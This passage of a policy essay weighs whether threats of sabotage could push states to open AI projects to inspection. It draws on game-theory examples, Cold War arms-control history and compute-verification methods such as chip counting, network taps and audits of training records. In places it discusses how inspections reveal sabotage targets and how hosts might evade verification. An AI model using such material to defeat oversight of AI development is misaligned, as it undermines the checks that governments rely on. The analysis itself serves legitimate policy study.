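So a very intrusive inspection could deter harmless states before it deterred guilty ones. This isn't inevitable, since disclosure may well harm a guilty state more. And if the bid for dominance were worth only 50, a guilty state would refuse any inspection whose harm to it exceeded 12. If the harm from disclosure were between 12 and 38, agreeing would then be good evidence of innocence. But a state willing to risk a war for dominance presumably values it more than an ordinary AI project.

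Patell and Guest find a similar problem with signals of good intentions in general. If dominance is valuable enough, an aggressive state will make sacrifices to appear restrained until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Unlike a public promise, an inspection has a chance of finding something the state wanted to hide.

A state's willingness to open up therefore proves little when the threat is strong. Most of the reassurance has to come from the inspectors' ability to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. A stronger threat can get them access, but it doesn't improve that ability. It may even make their job harder, since more guilty states will agree to inspections and prepare for them.

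### When silence looks like guilt

A state might also open its project before anyone demands it, because it worries about what rivals will infer from its silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained this logic in 1981 for sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. Sellers with excellent goods prove their quality. Buyers then assume that the remaining sellers' goods are worse than average, which gives the best of those sellers a reason to prove their quality too. This continues until only the sellers with the worst goods stay silent, and buyers take silence to mean that the goods are bad.

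Suppose four states each have an AI project, and a fully informed observer would put the chances that the projects are bids for dominance at 5%, 10%, 20% and 45%. A rival that can't tell them apart assigns each the average, 20%, and leaves them all alone because its threshold for attacking is 25%. If the states with the two lowest-risk projects then prove how low their risk is, perhaps to attract foreign investment, the average for the two silent projects rises to 32.5%. The state with the 20% project was safe from attack while everyone was silent, but now it has to disclose or face attack. If it discloses, only the 45% project remains silent.

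This requires that disclosure put little burden on the state, that the rival can check what is disclosed, and that the rival knows the silent state has something to disclose. AI projects may meet none of these requirements.

The most obvious problem is that inspection could expose a company's training methods, which may be worth more to it than the expected loss from sabotage. A harmless host may therefore refuse inspection for commercial reasons, and if many do, refusal is weak evidence of danger. Suppose that 10 projects in 100 are dangerous and that all 10 of their hosts refuse. If half of the 90 harmless hosts also refuse, only about 18% of the refusals come from dangerous projects, and the rival has no reason to attack. If just one harmless host in ten refuses, the figure rises to about 53%, and the rival attacks.

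How a rival interprets a state's silence therefore depends on what other states do. Governments don't normally let rivals examine their companies' most valuable work, so a refusal today would reveal little. If inspections became routine, the same refusal would look alarming. The first few disclosures are the hardest to get, because the states that open up first accept all the drawbacks of disclosure before there is a custom that makes their openness count for more.

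A host may also be unable to disclose what its rival wants to know. A government may know little about the experiments its own companies are running, and a developer may be unsure what a training run will produce until it ends. Silence is therefore not proof that the host is hiding something, and a rival that doesn't understand this might attack a state that didn't know the answer.

Some states also have reasons for silence unrelated to the rival accusing them. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Saddam Hussein had kept his weapons programmes ambiguous partly to deter Iran. A government could similarly let a neighbour overestimate its AI projects, and a more distant power might take the ambiguity as a sign of guilt.

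Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening a project and dismissing demands for transparency as ample confirmation of belligerence, which assumes that harmless states would rarely do the same. That assumption is more plausible given their condition that the rival first go through several rounds of escalation. A state that still refuses after those rounds has passed up several chances to clear itself. But the escalation may also have made it more afraid of the rival and less willing to reveal anything.

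### Forbidding an act and demanding one

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence. To deter a rival, a state says what it won't tolerate and waits, and the rival can avoid punishment by doing nothing. To compel a rival, a state demands that it do something, usually by a deadline, and threatens to punish it if it doesn't. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States used a naval quarantine to deter ships from bringing more weapons to Cuba, but it had to compel the Soviet Union to remove the missiles already there.

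MIRI defines deterrence as dissuading a party from taking an unwanted action. "Don't start an intelligence recursion" is therefore a deterrent threat, while "Let our inspectors in by March, or we will sabotage your data centres" is a compellent one, because a state can defy it by doing nothing. Success at deterring attacks or invasions is thus only loosely relevant to whether a threat could open up an AI project.

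Schelling thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence. A government that obeys a deterrent threat can claim that it never planned to do the forbidden thing. A government that lets in foreign inspectors after an ultimatum has given way in full view of its opponents at home and abroad. If the deadline passes, the state that made the demand has to attack or back down, whereas a deterrent threat can stand for decades without being carried out.

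A demand for inspection also has to be more precise than a redline. Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguous redlines, and point out that American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on critical infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response. Ambiguity seems reasonable for deterrence, because a rival that is unsure where the line is may keep well away from it. But a host can't comply with an inspection demand unless it knows which sites to open, what the inspectors may examine and when they will be satisfied. If the demand stays vague, the host may suspect that each concession will lead to another.

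In the worked example, whether a threat to punish refusal is believable depends on p. At p = 0.4, the rival would lose 20 by attacking but avert an expected loss of 32, so it would want to attack even if it had never made a threat. At p = 0.1, attacking would avert an expected loss of only 8, so the host could safely refuse unless refusal itself made the rival much more suspicious. The threat therefore gives the rival leverage mainly over hosts it already has reason to attack.

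Setting the rule before the projects exist might reduce these problems. If states announced that they would sabotage any training site above a certain size that had not admitted inspectors, the forbidden act would be building a large site without inspectors. A state could obey by building smaller sites, and nobody would have to give way in public. But the companies with the largest projects have already built big data centres, so for them the demand would still be compellence.

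Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the state pursuing total dominance is the one being coercive. They may be right about who is to blame when a project really is a bid for dominance. But the rival demands an inspection because it doesn't yet know whether it is, and a state whose project is harmless would experience the demand as coercion.

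### If stopping costs as much as being sabotaged

In a commentary for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Rehman and his co-authors also raise what I think is the most serious objection to the threat itself, which is that even a believable threat may not stop a state from pursuing superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that halting development "would entail essentially the same costs" as being sabotaged, because either way the state loses its programme. David Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, similarly argues that sabotage would not harm a determined state enough to deter it.

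The objection is even stronger in the worked example, where the host should never stop if the rival can threaten only the loss of the project. A host that halts its project keeps nothing, while one that carries on can expect to keep 10 out of 50, because sabotage fails a fifth of the time.

The objection leaves out that an attack could kill people, damage other infrastructure or start a war, whereas halting would do none of these. A state would also lose less by halting if its rival halted too, since much of the reason to race is the fear that someone else will win. These points weaken the objection but don't remove it, especially for covert sabotage, which is supposed to carry little risk of war.

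The objection is much weaker against a demand for inspection. A harmless host that admits inspectors loses some secrets but keeps its project, so it ends up with 48 minus whatever it loses through disclosure. It has a great deal to lose by refusing. The threat of sabotage may therefore be better at getting states to open their projects than to abandon them, provided the rival spares projects that pass inspection.

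A state that is still deciding whether to bid for dominance gains nothing by staying harmless if its rival attacks every suspicious project. It can expect to keep a fifth of its project's value either way, so it might as well pursue whichever project is worth more. If its rival spares projects that pass inspection, a harmless project is worth 48 and a bid is worth 44% of its full value, before subtracting what the state loses by disclosing, which is the same for both. The state should then stay harmless unless it values dominance at more than about 109, a little over twice the value of its ordinary project. If the inspectors caught 95% of dangerous projects, that threshold would rise to 200.

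On these numbers, inspection could deter a moderately tempted state but not one that would accept almost any loss to gain dominance. Inspection also works only if the harmless version of the project is worth having. If most of the value of advanced AI comes from the activity that rivals forbid, a state would lose nearly as much by giving up that activity as by halting the project, and the RAND objection applies again.

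Part of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply comes close to this argument. They want states to threaten sabotage against especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so that a racing state has a reason to choose safer ones. They also say that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage has to divert money from research to protection, and escalating interventions would show it how seriously its rivals take the matter.

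That is a more modest claim than that nobody will try for dominance. Slowing a determined state and raising its costs might be worthwhile, but its rivals would still have to decide what to do when it carried on. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the rivals could then consider "sober next steps", but that in practice they don't expect a state to keep going despite such a robust response. That expectation is a prediction about how governments would behave, and the RAND researchers object that governments might behave otherwise.

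In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja make the more ambitious claim that deterrence offers an "organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that wary states won't accept voluntary limits unless they can detect violations and stop them. The ability to sabotage a project lets states stop violations, and the fear of sabotage gives them a reason to set up verification. States can therefore begin with espionage and threats, which they control themselves, and later add agreed inspections. Even states reluctant to cooperate could come under pressure to accept arrangements that benefit both sides.

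I find this plausible as an account of why states might want verification, but less convincing as an account of how they would get there. In the early stages, each side spies on the other and prepares to disable its data centres, which could make both more secretive. Cooperation requires states to respond to this pressure by opening up their projects rather than hardening them. Their choice depends not only on the threat, but also on how the drawbacks of each option compare and whether any inspection would convince the rival.

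The available game theory suggests that openness would do little to prevent sabotage in the early stages. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both countries would see the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but sabotage is the better choice for each no matter what the other does, so they sabotage each other. An inspection wouldn't help in such a game, because neither side is mistaken about the other and neither side's choice depends on what it would learn.

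Root then adds decisive "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, since repetition often makes cooperation easier by letting players punish each other for cheating. In Root's model, cooperation could become possible if both countries face a growing danger from misuse, AI systems that don't do what their developers intend, or the spread of the technology to others. This route to cooperation relies on a shared fear of AI rather than on the fear of each other's sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. It also leads to cooperation on non-proliferation, which states could pursue without showing each other their most advanced projects.

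Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, later recommended mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rather than relying on threats of preventive war. This approach would avoid the humiliation of an ultimatum, and states might be more willing to open up to a rival that was also restraining itself. But in the worked example, a harmless host has a reason to disclose only because it expects an attack. If restraint and resilience made an attack unlikely, the host would be safer but would have less reason to show anyone its project.

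## Does showing a project make it easier to attack or copy?

The worked example counted lost secrets against the host, but it assumed, in the host's favour, that an inspection would not make the rival any better at sabotage. When a state that has been considering sabotage sends inspectors to find out what a data centre is training, they will also see where the power comes in, how the cooling works and which staff hold the keys.

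### Why arms control is rare

Arms races waste money, but states seldom agree to limit them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because the inspections needed to prove compliance can also make a state less secure. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but a state could remove this fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked. States rarely do, because an inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

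Their formal model has two states, one that might arm and one that might respond. In each round, the responding state either proposes how to divide what they are disputing or takes drastic action, such as an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to arm in secret. Opening up makes secret arming easier to detect, but it can also make the drastic action more effective.

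For a deal to hold, a state must expect to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in one round, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the value that the deal creates for the two sides together, G is how much better off a cheating side would be with new weapons than if its rival caught and punished it, and c is the cost of the attempt. The future counts for slightly less than the present, by the factor δ. If new weapons would come quickly or matter a great deal, monitoring has to be better.

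There is also a limit to how much the arming state can safely reveal. No division will keep both sides in the deal if what the responding state could get by attacking an opened-up rival, added to what the arming state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, exceeds everything there is to share. Monitoring therefore has a minimum, set by the need to catch cheating, and a maximum, set by the danger of attack. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, however much it would save both sides.

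In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, even if arming were fast and decisive and the response slow. This surprising result is encouraging for AI, where governments fear just such a fast, decisive shift. Debs and Monteiro had found that peace holds if everyone can see the decision to arm. Coe and Vaynman's model goes further by letting a state choose to make that decision visible, so secrecy leads to war only when the rival can't promise not to exploit what it sees.

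The model fits AI imperfectly. It leaves out the civilian value of whatever a state gives up to make monitoring easier. Coe and Vaynman mention that between the world wars the great powers could have made armies easier to monitor by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, at a great loss to their economies. Some limits on AI might do nearly as much economic damage. The model also lets a state remove the advantage its rival gained from inspections by shutting out the inspectors, but in reality the rival would keep information such as floor plans.

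Coe and Vaynman test the theory on negotiations over Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, conventional arms between the world wars, and American and Soviet weapons in the Cold War. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and checking that they hadn't would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and if the French had found out, its guarantee to them would have looked worthless. The Americans worried that Japan would learn too much about their defences in the Philippines.

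These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the theory applies widely. The evidence is mostly what officials wrote and said at the time. It is reasonably good evidence that the trade-off worried them, but weaker evidence that states would have reached deals without that worry, because the negotiations had many other problems.

### What a rival could learn from an AI project

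An inspection could help a rival choose its targets. Besides studying the power and cooling systems, the rival might learn where the developers keep copies of a model, how their networks connect, and which employees it could bribe. This danger falls mainly on the leader, whose project rivals most want to stop. But a follower with only two or three large sites would lose more from the exposure of each. Some of the information would go out of date, because a company can change its passwords and move its backup copies after the inspectors leave, but the location of a cooling plant would stay useful because the plant can't easily be moved.

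Governments have taken this danger seriously before. Coe and Vaynman cite a top-secret 1963 paper, prepared for the American arms control agency, according to which the main Soviet objection to inspections was military. Access to Soviet territory might have given the Americans more targets and made a strike against Soviet weapons more effective.

A rival could also copy what it sees, and the leader has the most to lose from this. The risk is hard to avoid in AI because the evidence of what a project is doing is often secret itself. For example, the code and training records that show whether AI systems are designing their own successors might also show a competitor how to make AI systems do this.

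However, copying can also make rivals less likely to attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against an American race to superintelligence, describes a dilemma for the leader. Rivals that can steal its work may keep up, leaving the leader with little gain from racing, while rivals that can't may attack. A leak through an inspection would likewise shrink the lead and so weaken the rivals' reason for sabotage. But the leader would not want to lose its lead, and a rival that copied a dangerous method might use it.

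Finally, an inspection could show that a state is weaker than it pretends, which would hurt the follower most. The follower might have fewer working chips than its rival believed, or depend on smuggled ones, and the leader could respond by tightening export controls or bargaining harder. But under MAIM, the follower deters the leader mainly through its ability to sabotage the leader's project, and an inspection of the follower's data centres would reveal little about that ability.

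In 1951 the CIA assessed whether the United States or the Soviet Union would gain more from mutual inspection. According to Coe and Vaynman, it expected the Soviet Union to learn a lot about atomic research, since Soviet intelligence then knew little about it, and the United States to gain more general information, because Soviet society was so closed. The United States and China may be in a similar position today. American companies have more technology worth copying, while the Chinese government probably keeps more secret in other areas.

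An inspection would add little to a rival's list of targets if its spies already knew the sites well, but technology would still leak. The spies plausibly do know the sites that well if Hendrycks is right about how much Chinese intelligence can see.

### Is a chip register also a target list?

The chip records that Hendrycks and colleagues want for use against smugglers could also tell an attacker where to aim.

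Disclosing the largest sites would hardly help an attacker. Katzke and Futerman point out that satellites and other national intelligence systems can easily observe the construction of a massive data centre, so an adversary would already know about it. But a register could reveal which of several similar buildings holds the newest chips, and where the small sites are. A state that had spread its chips over many modest sites to survive an attack would lose much of that protection by disclosing their locations. Chips that report their own location, which Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest, would be an even greater risk, because anyone who broke into the reporting system would be able to track them in real time.

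A government could avoid most of this and still help against smuggling by keeping the addresses to itself, giving other governments only totals, and answering questions about the serial numbers of chips that turn up in the wrong place. This version of the register is the safest to share, but it would do little to reassure a rival that fears a hidden project, because the rival would want addresses so it could inspect the sites.

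### The worked example with a better-informed attacker

In the earlier example, the rival attacked if it put the probability of a bid for dominance, p, above 0.25. It expected sabotage to work 80% of the time and to cost it 20, and a successful bid would have cost it 100. Now suppose that an inspection raises the chance of successful sabotage to 0.95 and cuts the cost of attacking to 12. The cost might fall because a rival that knows exactly which equipment matters can disable it quietly instead of firing missiles. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones. The rival now attacks if

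p > 12 ÷ (0.95 × 100) ≈ 0.13.

A clean report still lowers p from 0.4 to about 0.17, but that is no longer enough to prevent an attack. For a clean report to be enough, inspectors would have to catch about 79% of dangerous projects, up from 53%.

| Effect of the inspection on sabotage | Rival attacks if p is above | Share of dangerous projects inspectors must catch |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.25 | 53% |
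| Success rises to 0.95 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Cost falls to 12 | 0.15 | 75% |
| Both | 0.13 | 79% |

Most of the damage comes from the attack's lower risk of starting a war, because sabotage was already likely to work. On these numbers, a host should worry more about information that lets a rival attack with little risk of war than about information that makes an attack more likely to succeed.

With the original inspectors, who catch 70%, a harmless host now does better by refusing inspection. The rival then attacks without the extra information, and the host can expect to keep 10 of the 50 its project is worth. If the host opens up, the rival attacks even after a clean report, and the host can expect to keep only 2.5.

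With better inspectors, the exposure would have a benefit. Suppose they catch 80% of dangerous projects, which is enough for a clean report to prevent an attack. If sabotage worked no better than before, a state should stay harmless unless it valued dominance at more than about 133. With the better-informed attacker, that figure rises to about 198, because a state that the inspectors catch is almost sure to lose its project. Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI projects to remain vulnerable, and this is a reason to agree with them. But 80% is barely above the minimum, so if the inspectors did slightly worse, a clean report would no longer prevent an attack and the host could lose its project.

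An inspection may also expose a project for longer than it reassures the rival. Suppose a project passes inspection, then changes enough over the next year that the rival's estimate of p rises to 0.2. The rival would have left the project alone at that estimate before the inspection, but it would now attack because the inspection made an attack easier.

### Whether cooperation is worth the exposure

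Katzke and Futerman think states should be willing to accept a fair amount of exposure because a race would be so dangerous. They adopt the assumptions of people who favour racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that, if so, a race could start a war, make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI, and concentrate so much power that the winner's own democracy might not survive. Each state would therefore prefer to hold back, provided the other does too.

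They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, reverses these last two payoffs, but only this version fits their text.) Unlike in Root's Prisoner's Dilemma, each state wants to do what the other does, so evidence about the other is useful.

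With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. But this conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for a state that holds back alone. They assume that governments see being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome, yet they score it only slightly below a mutual race. If they scored it −50 instead of 0, a state should hold back only if it was at least about 86% sure its rival would too. Verification would then have to be very good and probably more intrusive.

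They accept that the transparency–security trade-off would probably defeat arms control for AI in general. Drawing on later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, they reason that inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses look alike, and learn more secrets when a technology is used throughout the economy. They think arms control would be easier for a superintelligence project, because it would need the very largest data centres and nothing in the economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed. States could also protect military secrets by keeping military AI systems out of the data centres used for training.

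This seems too hopeful. A satellite can show a data centre's size but not what it is training, and a company may use the same chips to serve its customers. Katzke and Futerman also discuss an agreement not to build superintelligence, under which a complying state would have no such project to protect. Under MAIM, by contrast, inspectors would examine projects that continue and hold valuable secrets. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that even the easier case, verifying an agreement not to build, could get harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use fewer chips.

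### Open Skies, satellites and the pledge of 1972

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military blueprints and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory without limit. The Soviets rejected the proposal. According to *Open Skies*, a history of the proposal, one of his aims was to test whether they were serious about disarmament.

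Nikita Khrushchev's son gives the reason in American Heritage's *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. He writes that Khrushchev was hiding weakness and worried that the West might attack with nuclear weapons if it found out. The Americans suspected instead that the Soviets were hiding something very dangerous. The U.S. State Department recounts that Khrushchev was also claiming to have numerous intercontinental missiles, and photographs would have cast doubt on that claim. A son's memoir is weaker evidence than a document from 1955, but the motive it describes is very like Britain's between the wars.

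American motives were mixed too. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident the Soviets would refuse and look bad. Marquardt, a scholar of international relations, argues more broadly that the United States uses calls for military transparency to discipline its rivals, and that this increases tension. A state facing a demand to open its AI projects might reasonably wonder whether its rivals want it to accept.

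In 1955, fear of attack made the Soviet Union more secretive, which is a serious problem for the idea that a threat can open up AI projects. A threatened state will disclose only if it thinks disclosure makes an attack less likely, and Khrushchev apparently thought the opposite. The Open Skies Treaty, which Hendrycks and his co-authors cite as a precedent, came much later, when states had become less afraid of each other. President Bush revived the 1955 proposal in May 1989, and the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty* credits a thaw in the Cold War with making it possible.

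The United States and the Soviet Union had accepted each other's satellites long before that. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower accepted Soviet satellites passing over the United States. According to the Stimson Center, he did so despite senior officers' misgivings, because an open society had more to gain than to lose from mutual transparency. The Soviet Union objected to spying from space until 1963, by which time it had its own spy satellites.

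Satellites exposed airfields, shipyards and missile silos, but not the inside of a factory or the design of a warhead. No government had to admit a foreigner or give in to a demand. To stop the satellites, a state would have had to shoot them down and would probably have lost its own. This was a realistic option, since the United States tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1959, according to a book review by ISSF, a forum for scholarship on international security. States seem to have tolerated satellites more because they were hard to stop and because states wanted to spy on their rivals in return than because they feared being attacked for refusing.

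In 1972 the two governments formalised this tolerance in the SALT I agreements, a treaty limiting missile defences and an accompanying agreement on offensive missiles. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of checking compliance, chiefly satellites, and not to obstruct them through deliberate concealment. The agreements exposed almost nothing new, but they protected the monitoring that both sides could already do.

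Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with a failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze both sides' missiles and bombers. The freeze needed on-site inspectors. The Soviets rejected them, and American officials privately didn't want them either, because they feared inspections would reveal warhead designs. SALT I could rely on satellites instead. Satellites could count launchers more reliably than missiles, so negotiators chose to limit silos and submarines.

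The comparison is imperfect. Coe and Vaynman date SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II, instead of 1972, and say that the launch of American spy satellites made the difference. But those satellites had been returning photographs since 1960. After 1964, their quality improved and people trusted them more. The Soviet Union had also built many more missiles. Coe and Vaynman note that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviets behind. By 1972 an accurate count was much less embarrassing for them, and knowing where the missiles were gave the Americans less hope of destroying them all.

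Historians disagree about why the superpowers wanted the agreements. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the missile-defence treaty served American aims of disarmament, stability and military advantage all at once. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) argues that the search for stability alone can't explain such negotiations, and that they were part of a wider effort to prevent war and contain challenges to the two superpowers' dominance. Fear of war was clearly one of the motives, but neither government obtained the pledge by threatening to attack if the other refused.

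The pledge did not make satellites safe either. *America Can Protect Its Satellites Without Kinetic Space Weapons* (Bateman, 2020) quotes the head of the CIA warning in 1978 that the Russians "can kill us in space". Each side still tolerated the other's satellites, even though the means to attack them existed.

Applying the 1972 approach to AI would mean limiting something a rival can check from outside, perhaps the size of data centres or the electricity they use. This would expose few secrets, but it would not show what the chips are doing, which is what a worried rival most wants to know.

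### Inspectors at the missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let inspectors in. It banned all American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles, many of which sat on mobile launchers that could move at night and evade satellites. During the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere, at any time.

Coe and Vaynman describe how this proposal collapsed once a treaty became likely and American officials realised it would apply to them too. Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Since almost any factory could in theory make missile parts, officials joked that the Soviets would be entitled to inspect the plant that made Froot Loops cereal. The CIA wanted to drop on-site inspections altogether.

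One Soviet factory made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the similar-looking SS-25, which it would allow. The Soviets worried that opening every canister to tell them apart would reveal far too much about the SS-25. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the missile's second stage, where the two types differed, through the closed canister. The treaty allowed permanent monitoring at one production site on each side, along with visits to declared bases. Both governments knew that some violations might escape notice.

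The Soviet position on inspections changed for political reasons as well as engineering ones. In a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the Soviet general staff objected that inspections in Europe would let the Americans "see all that shame", meaning weak and disorganised divisions. The political leaders overruled him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that opposition to inspections had mostly been an effort to hide inadequacies. Letting in inspectors may also have given Gorbachev more control over his military. The Soviets had already accepted inspections in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where they had nothing to hide, so they did not object to inspections on principle.

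Coe and Vaynman count the INF Treaty as a success for their theory because both sides came to see the trade-off as mild and then signed. But a government that has decided it wants a treaty has strong reason to conclude that the risks are acceptable, so that decision may partly explain the reassessment. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise thinks some questions must be settled before anyone can seriously consider how to make an agreement enforceable.

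Fear was one reason for the treaty. American Pershing II missiles could reach the Soviet leadership in Moscow within minutes, and both sides thought such weapons made war more likely. But the danger was at least as great in 1983, when the Soviets refused the kind of inspections they accepted in 1987. Narrower inspections and a different leadership better explain the change.

The argument inside the Soviet government could easily recur over AI. A company that wants to keep out foreign inspectors will say that they threaten national security, and it may be right. But it may also be embarrassed by its poor security or by how little it understands its own systems. A government that wants more control over its AI companies might find the inspectors useful, as Gorbachev did.

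## What could states inspect, and what would an inspection prove?

The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory had to measure only one difference between the banned and permitted missiles. Inspectors have no test that simple for AI, because dangerous and harmless projects can use the same chips and buildings. A rival would have to look further inside to tell them apart. It could count the chips, visit the data centres, monitor what the chips are doing, read the developer's research records, or examine the code and the models.

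Most proposals start with compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) starts there because compute is the part of AI development that outsiders can detect most easily. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten methods. States can use some of them alone, while others need either a host that will admit inspectors or an agreement about the hardware.

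### Counting and locating the chips

Counting a state's chips gives an upper bound on the size of the model it could be training. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft from MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Outside monitored facilities, it would also prohibit keeping chips in one place with more combined computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is a high-end Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

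A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. If a rival knew that every unmonitored group of chips was this small, it could be fairly confident that no group was training a large model on its own.

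New chips are easier to count than those already sold, because few factories make them and inspectors could register each chip as it leaves. Scher and colleagues would look for chips already sold by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, espionage, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

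A count of chips could miss many that were smuggled. A working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. If 140,000 chips each performed as well as an H100 and ran together, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five hours.

Chips that report their own location would make it easier to keep a count up to date. But Scher and colleagues describe such remote methods as early-stage, and an owner could decline to install the necessary update. As of 2026, states could count new chips fairly soon if they agreed to, but they would be much less sure about the old ones.

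### Visiting declared data centres

Large data centres are easier to check than individual chips, and outsiders already do some of this checking without permission. *Data Centers*, a public database from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the power, compute and cost of large sites from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* map covered 75 sites in August 2026.

These independent checks matter because companies' announcements can mislead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that announcements about a site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis didn't match the activity there. A company may exaggerate its progress to impress investors, and a foreign government that believed it might be alarmed by a project that barely exists.

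Inspectors on site could also check serial numbers and measure how much electricity the chips draw. These checks would show whether a declaration was accurate for that site, but not whether the state had declared every site or what the chips were doing. States could begin such visits quickly, since the visits require permission more than new technology.

### Monitoring how the chips are used

Training a model produces different network traffic from running a finished one (inference). During training, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange large updates to the model's weights, while during inference a group of chips mostly receives prompts and sends back short replies. Devices called network taps could record this traffic, but MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) explains that they would have to intercept all or nearly all communication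 to be effective.

Naci Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the same institute, describes how a rival could use the taps without reading the traffic:

1. The taps record the work the chips do and compute a hash of each record. A hash is a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anybody alters the record.
2. The rival receives only the hashes, while the host keeps the records.
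3. The rival later picks some hashes at random, and the host has to produce the matching records.
4. Isolated computers check those records, partly by repeating the original computation, and release only the information that both sides agreed to disclose.

Checking a random sample of jobs is a powerful way to catch violations, but only among the jobs that the taps record. Suppose one in every 1,000 recorded jobs breaks the rules. Checking 5,000 recorded jobs at random would catch at least one violation more than 99% of the time, whether the data centre ran a million jobs or a billion. If only one job in a million broke the rules, the same check would catch one about 0.5% of the time. Cankaya accepts that some cheating may go undetected, provided it is too small to matter.

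Inspectors would also need to know more than whether chips are training or running a model, because much of the research in an intelligence recursion would be done by running models. Cankaya thinks broad measures, such as the share of compute that goes to training, provide too little evidence of compliance, so the taps would need to identify each job. The hardest violation to detect would be a host secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

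Cankaya wants a system that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the hardware's cost. Nobody has yet shown that such a system works as a whole. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that researchers are developing components and pilots, though Amodo works on verification hardware and has an interest in the field's success. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as tiny and short of people and money.

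### Reading training and research records

To recognise a recursion, inspectors would need to know whether people or AI systems are designing the next model. They could examine experiment plans, training logs and the instructions researchers give to AI systems, and they could interview the researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the most advanced research.

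Such records could show that people still choose the experiments and approve the results. But a company could keep a second set of records, and a researcher could lie or work on an idea at home. Interviews and whistleblowers make a secret harder to keep, but they don't prove that there isn't one.

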